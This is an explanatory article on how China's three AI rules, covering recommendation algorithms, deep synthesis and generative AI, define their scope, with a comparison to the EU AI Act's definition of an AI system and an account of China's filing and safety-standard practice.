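# How China's algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules define what they regulate

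## Two ways to say what an AI rule covers

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules, each aimed at one kind of technology and the services that companies build on it. Of the three core rules, the recommendation provisions cover the algorithms that pick and order what people see in a news feed or on a search page. The deep synthesis provisions are named after the official term for using machines to produce or alter text, sound and images, including deepfakes. The generative AI measures cover services such as chatbots. These rules place detailed duties on companies, such as labelling synthetic video and letting users switch off personalised recommendations.

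These rules do not rest on a general legal definition of AI. Legal 500, a publisher of guides for lawyers, reports that mainland Chinese laws and regulations contained no specialised definition of the term as of mid-2026. Some national standards and guidelines do define it, in one case as involving the use of computers to simulate or extend human intelligence, but these are only recommendations. The term 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") does not appear in the Chinese text of the algorithmic recommendation provisions that accompanies DigiChina's *Translation* (2022).

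One statute, the Cybersecurity Law, now addresses AI by name. Its new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethical governance and security supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The government has not published a draft of a general AI law, though MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its 2026 agenda. For now, companies face rules for different subcategories of AI technologies and services, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

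### Who makes the rules, and how much they weigh

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet content regulator, led the drafting of all three sets of rules. According to Matt Sheehan's 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, the CAC usually writes the draft, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries, and then adds other ministries as co-signatories when the text becomes final. This wins support in the bureaucracy and strengthens enforcement. For example, the August 2021 draft of the recommendation provisions put only the CAC in charge, and the final version added three other bodies.

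Co-signing also has a legal basis. Article 92 of the Legislation Law, as translated in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), requires a matter that falls to two or more departments to be handled through either a State Council regulation or a joint rule from those departments. The CAC and its partners chose joint rules. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) accordingly classes the deep synthesis provisions as a "departmental rule" (部门规章).

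Departmental rules are binding, as NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) notes, but they rank below both statutes and administrative regulations. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes statutes, which rank highest in ordinary legislation. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which come next. A department may not use a rule to add to people's obligations unless a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order gives it grounds to do so. The State Council may also change or annul a rule it finds inappropriate.

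This explains several features of the texts. Each opens by listing the statutes it relies on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The recommendation provisions and the deep synthesis provisions also expressly give precedence to any statute or administrative regulation with different terms. For many breaches of the recommendation provisions, regulators first apply any penalty set by the statutes, and may impose the provisions' own fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only where the statutes set none.

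All departmental rules have equal authority, so when the definitions in two of them cover the same service, neither rule prevails by rank. If their provisions conflict, the State Council decides.

| Rule | Signed | In force | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation provisions | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC; the ministries for industry and information technology and for public security; the market regulator |
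| Deep synthesis provisions | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC; the ministries for industry and information technology and for public security |
| Generative AI measures | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC; the same two ministries, plus those for education and for science and technology; the economic planning agency; the broadcasting regulator |

Sources often give different years for the same rule because some use the date it was signed and others the date it took effect. Sheehan writes of the "2021 regulation" on recommendation algorithms, while a lawyer advising a client would more likely date it to March 2022, when it took effect. The CAC also approves a text at an internal meeting before the other signatories agree to it. For the deep synthesis provisions, that meeting took place on 3 November 2022, which China Justice Observer gives as their date of issue.

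### The parts of a scope clause

In all three Chinese rules, Article 2 is the scope clause, which defines what the rule applies to. It has four elements: a technology, a type of service, the recipients of that service and a territory.

The recommendation provisions apply to the use of "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide "Internet information services" in mainland China. That supplies the technology, the service and the territory. The recipients appear one paragraph later, where the article describes the technology as a means of providing information to users. The deep synthesis provisions keep the frame and change the technology. (The English translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) omits the territorial phrase from Article 2, but the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*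 (2022), includes it.)

In the Chinese text of the generative AI measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the territorial phrase modifies the public that receives the service, whereas in the two earlier rules it modifies the use of the technology. The newer wording fits services that foreign companies run from abroad for people in China. Under Article 20 of the measures, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the CAC notifies other bodies to take technical steps against such services if they break Chinese rules.

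Any of the four elements can limit what a rule covers. If the limit is the technology, a company and its regulator have to argue about how the software works, and the rule may not cover a new technique. If the limit is who receives the service, the software hardly matters. For example, the generative AI measures do not apply when a bank runs a language model to help its own staff draft letters, but they do apply if the bank then opens the same model to the public in mainland China.

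When the measures came out, the Han Kun lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explained in *平衡与发展* that limiting the measures to services for the public within China excludes research and companies' internal use, which relieves developers of much of the compliance burden while they are still building a model. A rule can also exclude some uses by limiting the type of service it covers. The deep synthesis provisions cover only services that companies provide over the internet, which Sheehan points out left a gap for generative AI that runs offline.

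### The European Union's definition

The European Union started from the other end. Its AI Act is a single law for AI across the economy, and Article 3(1) defines an "AI system" in general terms. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that definition into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based, which takes in both hardware and software.
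2. Its design gives it some level of autonomy, meaning a degree of independence from human involvement.
3. It may adapt after deployment, by learning while in use. The word "may" makes this element optional.
4. It has objectives, which may be explicit, where a developer has coded them, or implicit in its behaviour or training data.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Those outputs are of kinds such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
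7. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

Inference is the most important part of the definition because it separates AI from ordinary software. Machine learning counts as inference, and so do older methods that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, but software that only executes rules written by people does not. The definition therefore covers a spam filter trained on labelled e-mails but not a database query for last month's customers.

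The Commission draws the boundary oddly in places, counting early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI but excluding a chess program that searches through moves and judges positions with hand-written rules. It warns against applying the definition mechanically and offers no exhaustive list. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

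None of the seven elements refers to a sector, a business model or an audience, so a video feed, a face-swapping tool and a chatbot can all qualify as AI systems, though in China they fall under different rules. The Act deals with actors and territory elsewhere. In the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2 covers, among others, any provider that places an AI system on the Union market, wherever the provider is established.

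Europe has one definition, in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, while China has three, but meeting the European definition usually creates no duties. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Duties depend on a second classification, by risk and use. Article 5 bans certain practices, Article 6 identifies high-risk systems, and Article 50 requires transparency from a limited set of systems.

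The EU's AI Act defines high-risk AI in two ways. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, describes the first, which covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots, fall under a separate chapter that sorts them by capability. A European company therefore has to check several definitions to learn its obligations, and some of these are based on particular applications, much as the Chinese rules are.

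### Vertical, iterative and centred on algorithms

On 10 July 2023, the day the CAC and its partners signed the generative AI measures, Sheehan published the best-known account of how the Chinese approach differs. He was therefore working from the April draft, which was stricter than the final version, but this difference does not affect his description of the structure.

He calls the Chinese rules vertical, meaning that they target specific applications or manifestations of a technology, while a horizontal law such as the AI Act tries to cover every application. He thinks no regulation is perfectly one or the other, and describes the Chinese rules as only "relatively vertical". Each covers a fairly large group of related applications. The recommendation provisions, for example, cover everything from social media feeds to the algorithms that set expected waiting times for food deliveries.

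Sheehan also calls the rules iterative. When the government finds a rule flawed or too narrow, it issues another that fixes the flaw or widens the scope. The draft generative AI rules did this to the deep synthesis provisions within five months of their signing. Sheehan added "for now" to both labels because the State Council had announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a draft AI law, which Chinese scholars expected to be more horizontal.

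The rest of Sheehan's description concerns what regulators target. A government can regulate training data, computing power or algorithms, or it can set requirements for what a product does and leave the method to the developer. He argues that China has focused on algorithms to an unusual degree. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm that recommended or filtered content. But he adds that regulators also ask about the sources of training data, and that many of the content requirements apply to results, whatever technique produced them.

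Those filings go to the algorithm registry, a CAC database that the recommendation provisions created and the two later rules reuse. Only providers of services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for social mobilization have to file, and the recommendation provisions define neither phrase. These providers must submit, among other things, the type of algorithm, its field of application and a self-assessment report within ten working days of launching the service. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial counterpart has 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish a limited version of the filing. The provider must then display the number on its site or app. These services also require a security assessment. Sheehan's summary, that all three regulations require developers to file, is a little too broad, because a service can fall within a rule's scope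 clause and be subject to its ordinary duties without having to register anything.

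## The first two definitions: recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, 2017 to 2022

### The campaign against Toutiao

Chinese state media wrote about "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) for years before the CAC put the phrase in the title of a rule. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) found that state media used the phrase every couple of months from 2014 to 2016, in passing, in stories about business and technology. From late 2016 they used it more often, many of the articles discussed the risks of algorithmic recommendation, and several attacked the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines").

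ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched Toutiao in 2012. The app picked stories for each reader based on what that person had read before. As of 2016 it claimed 175 million monthly users who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on it, according to TechNode's *Chinese state media criticizes AI-driven news distribution, naming Toutiao* (2017). In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao was a neutral platform that had no values to teach and didn't need an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the People's Daily, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, replied in an editorial that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

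The criticism grew through 2017. A July commentary in the paper, which the China Media Project (2017) translated as "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms", complained that apps kept showing readers more of whatever they had just opened and gave them no right to refuse. The paper's website then ran an attack each day from 18 to 20 September. The first objected that a robot chose what to recommend and followed "only one standard" (Laskai's translation in *Arguing with Robots*), whether content would grab attention. The second said that such apps shut readers inside an "information cocoon". The third accused Toutiao of harming creators through copyright infringement and ended by asking the government to improve its regulations.

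Some complaints were about ordinary abuses, such as deceptive medical advertisements, but Sheehan argues that the main concern was control over what people see. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, and Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm. Bans on particular content could not fix this, because a feed full of lawful celebrity gossip still left out the party's news. One user told Laskai that he liked the app because it filtered out state media.

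Regulators first punished the company behind Toutiao. In April 2018, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) made app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks. In December 2019 the CAC issued a broad rule on online content that told platforms to use personalisation algorithms to promote "positive" information, but recommendation was a minor part of it. A year later the Communist Party's Central Committee put algorithmic recommendation on a list of matters that needed regulation. On 27 August 2021 the CAC published draft rules, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021).

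### The five types in Article 2

The final recommendation provisions define their subject by listing five types of algorithm. The table gives each type as it appears in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), with an example from the first 30 filings that the CAC made public from its algorithm registry, in August 2022. McGregor (2022) reported the release in *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms*.

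| Type | Chinese term | Example | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative or synthetic | 生成合成类 | The video app Kuaishou edits and restyles users' photos and clips | 2 |
| Personalized recommendation | 个性化推送类 | Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, picks videos from a user's past behaviour | 17 |
| Ranking and selection | 排序精选类 | The microblogging site Weibo orders its list of trending topics | 4 |
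| Search filtering | 检索过滤类 | The search engine Baidu finds pages that match a query | 4 |
| Dispatching and decision-making | 调度决策类 | The delivery company Meituan estimates arrival times and matches orders with riders | 3 |

ByteDance's filing for Douyin also covers Toutiao, so the app that started the campaign sits in the largest group.

The list ends with the character 等, which DigiChina translates as "and other such", so a company cannot avoid the provisions by showing that its algorithm belongs to none of the five types. Article 2 does not require machine learning either. An online shop that ranks products with a fixed formula based on last week's sales uses a ranking algorithm, although the European Commission's guidelines would treat the same formula as ordinary software.

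The category covers only algorithms that a company uses "to provide information to users" as part of an internet information service, such as one a delivery app uses to tell a customer when dinner will arrive. A program that schedules machines inside a factory makes decisions, but it is not covered because it gives no information to the users of an online service.

In practice this limit is loose, and some algorithms on the CAC's list of August 2022 fit their categories poorly. Baidu used the "search filtering" category for an algorithm that detects and deals with illegal posts, though its purpose is to keep information away from users. DingTalk, a workplace messaging app, registered its voice message transcription tool as "generative or synthetic". The logistics company Cainiao registered its forecast of parcel arrival times under dispatching, though the algorithm's description does not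 refer to dispatching.

### Delivery riders, competition and the word "recommendation"

In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". China had about six million food delivery riders, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated pay. As the companies competed, they often tuned the algorithms to push times and pay as low as possible. The article described riders who ran red lights to meet their deadlines, and some who died. It drew heavily on Chinese sociologists who had spent years surveying delivery workers.

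The public was furious, and the government responded the next summer. In July 2021 the market regulator and the CAC led seven agencies in telling platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC included worker protections in its draft recommendation provisions. Advisers involved in the drafting told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry were the reason.

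The result is Article 20, which requires providers of "work dispatch services" to protect workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, hours and rewards. Worker protection was new to the CAC's agenda, which had been about content, but it was not a late change to the text. Although Sheehan describes the article as an addition made between the draft and the final version, he also says the August draft already contained worker protections, and DigiChina's summary of the changes lists no new ones.

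Article 15, on competition, was a late addition. It forbids providers from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict other internet companies or engage in monopolistic conduct. The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's antitrust authority, joined as a signatory of the final version, and both DigiChina and Sheehan think the agency was probably responsible for the article. This is a good inference from the timing and from the agency's campaign against large platforms in those years.

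The provisions set no fine of their own for breaching either article. Under Article 32, regulators handle breaches according to other laws and rules. The CAC therefore extended its category to gig work and competition without creating new penalties for either. Companies still reacted. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan claims in its public filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan has heard, however, that riders' work remains gruelling.

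By the time the provisions took effect, "recommendation" described only part of what they covered. The word fits the 17 filings for personalised feeds, but it fits a search engine less well, and an order sent to a delivery rider with a deadline is not a recommendation in any normal sense. The Chinese word for recommendation, 推荐, does not appear in the names of the five types, since 个性化推送 literally means "personalised push". A more accurate name would be "algorithms that determine what information people get from an online service".

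The old name also makes the duties somewhat awkward. Article 17 requires providers either to offer users an option that does not target their personal characteristics or to let them switch algorithmic recommendation off. Switching it off makes sense for a news feed, which a reader can still browse by date or topic. A search engine or dispatch service would do nothing with its algorithm switched off, so only the non-targeted option is much use for those services.

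The provisions deal with this variety by adding separate articles for particular services. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a March 2022 commentary from the Cyberspace Administration of China, praises the articles on minors, elderly people, workers and consumers for avoiding "one-size-fits-all" legislation. That is a fair description of the duties, but the definition itself is close to one-size-fits-all for consumer internet services.

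### From deepfakes to deep synthesis

The second rule grew out of concern about deepfakes, realistic fake images or sounds made with AI. The English word comes from the username of a Reddit user who, in late 2017, put famous women's faces onto performers in pornographic films. Chinese interest rose sharply in February 2019, when a user known as "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip went viral, and he removed it and apologised within two days. In April a committee of the legislature announced changes to the civil code that would ban using "information technology fabrication" to violate a person's rights over their likeness.

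In August 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. That November, the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video. TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019) reported that platforms had to mark material more clearly if it used deepfakes, deep learning, virtual reality or other new technologies. The rules also banned using deep learning to create or spread fake news. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to Zao, and he criticises their vague scope.

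In its December 2020 list, the Central Committee called for rules on "deepfakes" (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery"), but the CAC used "deep synthesis" (深度合成) in the title of its January 2022 draft. The agency's explanatory note, in the Chinese part of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), mentions deepfakes when citing the party's call and uses the new term everywhere else.

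The term "deep synthesis" had come from industry. Tencent, which owns WeChat and also runs streaming platforms, a film studio and some very successful games, had a lot to lose from a harsh rule on AI-generated media. In May 2020 its in-house policy institute argued in a report that calling all such media deepfakes was "amateur and unscientific". The institute proposed the new term as a neutral alternative and described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. It acknowledged the risks of fraud and misinformation but asked governments not to rush. Tencent similarly urged regulators to "be prudent" in another white paper, according to MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*.

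Sheehan found that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before the May report. He doesn't know how the term got into the draft. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or regulators may have picked up a term that was already circulating. He also suggests that the report may have partly backfired. To show how useful the technology was, Tencent had drawn attention to many kinds of generated media besides deepfakes, and the rule ended up covering them. But he says regulators may have been planning a broad rule anyway.

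The Chinese texts give some support to that second possibility. The recommendation provisions, which the CAC and its partners signed a month before the deep synthesis draft came out, already listed "generative or synthetic" algorithms without limiting them to faces or fakes. The CAC's note presents the new rule as clarifying and refining earlier requirements, including those on generative or synthetic algorithms. The agency therefore already had a broad category and may only have needed a name for it. This does not rule out Tencent's influence, since the recommendation provisions also came more than a year after the company's report.

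### What Article 23 covers

Article 23 of the final deep synthesis provisions starts with a general formula. Deep synthesis technology means technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality and other generative or synthetic algorithms to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other online information. Six groups of technologies follow, after the words "including but not limited to":

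1. Generating or editing text, for example by writing passages, changing the style of a text or answering questions.
2. Generating or editing speech, for example by reading text aloud or converting one voice into another.
3. Generating or editing other sound, such as music.
4. Generating or editing biometric features in images and video, for example by swapping faces or changing a person's posture.
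5. Generating or editing other features of images and video, for example by enhancing or repairing a picture.
6. Generating or editing digital people and virtual scenes, for example through 3D reconstruction.

Face swaps, the subject of the 2019 scandals, are one example in the fourth group. The definition also covers programs that sharpen old photographs or build 3D models of buildings. Because it includes question-and-answer dialogue, it already covered chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing.

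Virtual reality is an odd item in this formula, since it is not an algorithm. The drafters probably combined the wording of the 2019 audiovisual rules, which mentioned deep learning and virtual reality together, with the phrase "generative or synthetic" from the recommendation provisions. The CAC's note on the draft mentions both phrases in a single sentence about existing requirements.

The agency changed the list between the draft and the final version. In the draft, the fifth group covered only image editing, through enhancement and repair. The final version adds image generation to that group and digital people to the sixth. These changes made the rule clearer but probably no wider, because the draft's general formula already included making images and its list was also open-ended.

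More importantly, the final version no longer counts companies that give technical support to deep synthesis services as providers, as the draft did. It defines them separately as "technical supporters" and gives them some of the providers' duties. For instance, a company that supplies a voice model to someone else's app must keep its training data secure and check its algorithms regularly.

The technology covered by the deep synthesis provisions is a subset of the technology covered by the recommendation provisions. In the official Chinese text, Article 23 of the deep synthesis provisions uses the term 生成合成类算法, and its first five characters, 生成合成类, are also the first type listed in Article 2 of the recommendation provisions. English readers can easily miss this connection because AGORA translates the Article 23 term as "generative sequencing algorithms", which sounds like a new category.

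The services covered by the two sets of provisions overlap almost as completely. The test in the recommendation provisions is whether a company uses the algorithm to provide information to users, and the test in the deep synthesis provisions is whether it makes online information. A face-swapping app does both when it shows a user the finished video. Kuaishou's editing tool was in the registry as a generative or synthetic algorithm five months before the deep synthesis provisions took effect. It is less clear whether those provisions cover DingTalk's transcription tool, which was in the same part of the registry. Article 23 mentions turning text into speech but not speech into text, so the company would have to decide whether a transcript counts as generated text.

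### Which services need a label

With a definition this broad, the drafters needed narrower categories to decide who has to do what. Labelling is the clearest case. Article 16 makes every deep synthesis provider add a technical mark to its output that does not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label, one that tells the public about the synthesis, for five kinds of service:

- services that imitate a person in writing, such as smart dialogue
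- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a person's identifying characteristics
- generated, swapped or manipulated faces and postures, and similar edits of identity
- realistic immersive scenes
- other services that generate content or significantly alter it

The five kinds of service listed in Article 17 need a label only if they "might cause confusion or mislead the public". The January 2022 draft required a label for every service on its list. Under the final text, providers of other services must offer users a labelling function and tell them about it, but users can decide whether to use it.

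Two photo tools illustrate the difference. An app that removes scratches from a family photograph uses deep synthesis technology under Article 23, so it must add the technical mark. It probably needs no conspicuous label, because it does not significantly alter the content. An app that puts the user's face on a film star needs a conspicuous label if viewers could mistake the result for real footage. Because this app handles faces, Article 14 also requires it to prompt the user to notify the person whose face is being edited and get that person's separate consent, and Article 15 requires it to carry out a security assessment.

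The fifth item on the label list is so general that nearly any generative service fits it. Whether a label is required therefore depends mostly on the risk of confusion, which the provisions do not define. A filter that turns a selfie into a cartoon plainly generates a new picture, but few people would mistake the cartoon for a photograph. A filter that makes the same person look ten years younger is much harder to classify.

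## Generative AI in 2023, and how the three definitions overlap

### Why the CAC wrote a third rule

The deep synthesis provisions already covered chatbots when ChatGPT came out, and Sheehan describes deep synthesis as what people now call generative AI. Even so, on 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft of new rules for almost exactly the same applications.

In Sheehan's account, the problem was mostly with the duties, which the CAC had designed for deepfakes. A label is much less useful on text from a large language model than on a fake video, because a chatbot's user usually knows that a machine is answering, and a label doesn't make the answer true or politically acceptable. The new models were also increasingly general-purpose. One model could draft a contract, explain a disease and write a political speech, so rules aimed at particular kinds of fakery suited it poorly.

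The texts support this explanation. For example, the deep synthesis provisions require training data to be kept secure and personal information to be handled lawfully. The April draft made providers responsible for the legality of all their data sources and for the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The final measures only require providers to take "effective measures" to improve these qualities.

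The gap for offline services was another reason. The final measures closed it, at least on paper, because their scope clause refers to "services", not "internet information services". Regulators now handle such products. In July and August 2026, the CAC accepted filings for seven generative AI services that run on the phone itself, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

### From the April draft to the final definition

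The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), and the final measures, in AGORA's copy, differ in these respects:

| | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Technologies that generate text, images, audio, video, code or other content "based on algorithms, models, or rules" | "Models and relevant technologies" able to generate content such as text, images, audio or video |
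| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no generative AI service to the mainland public |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service, before it opens to the public | Only services that meet the public opinion test |

The word "rules" made the draft definition very wide. A weather site that inserts today's temperature into a fixed sentence generates text from a rule, so the draft seemed to cover it. The final wording would cover the site only if its template counted as a model or a "relevant technology". The final version also drops the word "code", but this probably changes nothing, since code is text and the list of content is open-ended.

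Neither version defines "artificial intelligence". The final definition, in Article 22, depends only on what a model can produce. It has no equivalent of the European test of inference, sets no minimum size and leaves "model" undefined. One practical advantage is that the definition will still fit if developers replace today's neural networks with some other kind of model.

Article 2 applies the measures only to services that generate content for the public, so using a model that can generate content isn't enough. If a shop uses a large language model only to sort customers' complaints into folders, the measures probably don't apply, even though the model could also write replies.

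### The public, and everyone else

The English translation of the draft makes the final measures seem to narrow the rules more than they did. In the translation, the draft applies to the development and use of generative AI products "and to the provision of services to the public", which would cover a university laboratory that never releases its model. The Chinese sentence can also be read as a single condition, covering those who develop or use such products to serve the public in mainland China. Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023) interprets it this way. On that reading, the exemption for research and internal use in the final measures made an existing limit explicit.

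The broad exemption lets companies, industry associations, schools, research institutes and cultural bodies develop and use generative AI freely as long as they don't offer it to the mainland public. It gives less freedom to a company that plans to launch a product later, because Article 7 applies to a provider's pre-training as well as its finished service. A developer that ignores the origin of its training data during research may have a model that it can't lawfully release.

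The measures don't define "the public" either. Services to the public clearly include a chatbot that anyone can download and exclude a tool that one company builds for its own staff. It is less clear whether they include software that a vendor sells to hundreds of companies.

Both versions include services offered through a programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive the output. The measures therefore still apply to a model developer that leaves the consumer app to another company. If a travel agency builds a public chatbot on the developer's model, both firms appear to be providers under Article 22. Unlike the deep synthesis provisions, the generative AI measures have no separate category for technical supporters and don't divide the duties between the two firms. This is a problem for the travel agency, which had no say in how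 the developer trained the model.

### How filing came to work like a licence

The generative AI measures rely on the older rules for two important duties. Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other content under the deep synthesis provisions. Article 17 requires services that meet the public opinion test to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under the recommendation provisions.

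Under the recommendation provisions, a company files after starting its service, and Article 17 of the generative AI measures does not turn that filing into a permit. Article 23 of the measures requires permits only where statutes or administrative regulations require them.

Practice has been different. The most detailed account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, spent April to June 2024 interviewing Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process. The lawyers described two parallel procedures. The ordinary algorithm filing is largely a formality. For generative services open to the public, the authorities then require a second filing for the model itself, and the company has to give the provincial CAC office test accounts before launch. If the CAC doesn't like the model's answers, the company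 adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said that practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow later.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, wrote that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and didn't need a licence. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan's account. If a company can't launch until an official has tested its product and agreed, it effectively needs a licence. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, though, including whether provincial offices ran their own tests, and they said that procedures kept changing.

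Zhang's description is a better fit for apps that use someone else's model. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), generative AI services file with the national CAC, while apps or functions that directly call an already filed model register with a local office. In both cases, the finished app must display the model's name and number.

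By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Many products get through the procedure, but it is much harder to know how many it delays or discourages, because the government publishes only the successful filings.

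### The safety standard

The CAC hasn't published the tests it runs, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that political and other content controls came first. The best guide to these tests is a national standard that supports the filing process. A standards committee circulated a draft in October 2023 and issued a technical document in February 2024. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

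It sets a limit for training data and another for output. A company must sample each data source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company can't use that source. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to subvert the state, copyright infringement and, for services such as medical information, answers that don't help the user.

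An appendix recommends that a company have at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks. Because the questions target those risks, a 90 percent pass rate doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. The company should also have at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, presumably because the easiest way to make a chatbot safe on these subjects is to make it refuse to discuss them.

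The standard is formally voluntary, but companies that need the CAC to accept their filings have a reason to follow it. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology are unsure how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

### One app under three rules

Suppose a company in Shanghai runs a free app with a chatbot, an image generator and a personalised feed of posts from other users. It trained its own models and wants to make them available to anyone in China. The table applies the three definitions to each function, but this is an interpretation of the texts, not an official ruling.

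| Function | Definitions it meets | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | All three: a generative algorithm that gives users information, a tool for question-and-answer dialogue, and a model that generates text for the public | Use lawful training data; take responsibility for answers as their producer; verify users' identities; review prompts and output; add a technical mark, and a visible label where people could be misled |
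| Image generator | All three, for the same reasons applied to images | The same duties; if it edits faces, also prompt users to get consent and carry out a security assessment |
| Personalised feed | The recommendation provisions only | Explain how the feed works; offer a non-personalised option or an off switch; let users delete the tags that describe their interests; show approved content in prominent places; protect minors |

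Filing records confirm part of this reading. In June 2023, before the generative AI measures were final, the CAC released a list of 41 deep synthesis filings that included Baidu's PLATO large model (Global Times, *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers*, 2023). Bit Wise found that most generative models, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot, are also filed under the deep synthesis provisions.

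The definitions apply to individual functions, not whole apps. If the company adds a machine-written summary above each post, that part of the feed becomes a generative service and has the duties in the chatbot's row. Launch timing also differs by function. The company can launch its feed and file the algorithm within ten working days of launch, but in practice it has to wait for the CAC before launching the chatbot or the image generator.

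Because a service must meet the duties in every rule that covers it, dropping a duty from one rule may change very little. The April 2023 draft required generative AI providers to verify their users' real identities. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* (2023) lists the removal of this requirement among the signs of a more flexible final text. But Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions, in AGORA's translation, also requires providers to verify identity, for instance through a mobile number or an identity card. The chatbot is also a deep synthesis service, so its operator still has to do the checks.

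### Systems outside all three rules

Three other systems illustrate the limits of the definitions. The rules don't name any of them, so whether each one is covered is again a matter of interpretation.

**A company's internal chatbot.** An insurer gives its staff a chatbot that answers questions about claims policy. The generative AI measures expressly exempt it. The recommendation and deep synthesis provisions probably don't apply either, because a private tool for employees is hard to call an internet information service. It is less clear whether the rules cover an outside vendor that supplies the chatbot. Baidu filed ERNIE separately as "technology support" for its products for business clients, and people in the industry told Bit Wise that regulators sometimes applied even the stricter model filing to products meant only for companies.

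**A hiring or credit-scoring model.** A bank's model gives each loan applicant a score, which only the loan officer sees. The score is not generated content in any ordinary sense, so the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures don't cover the model. The recommendation provisions come closer to covering it because their list includes "decision-making" algorithms, but the score gives no information to users of an online service.

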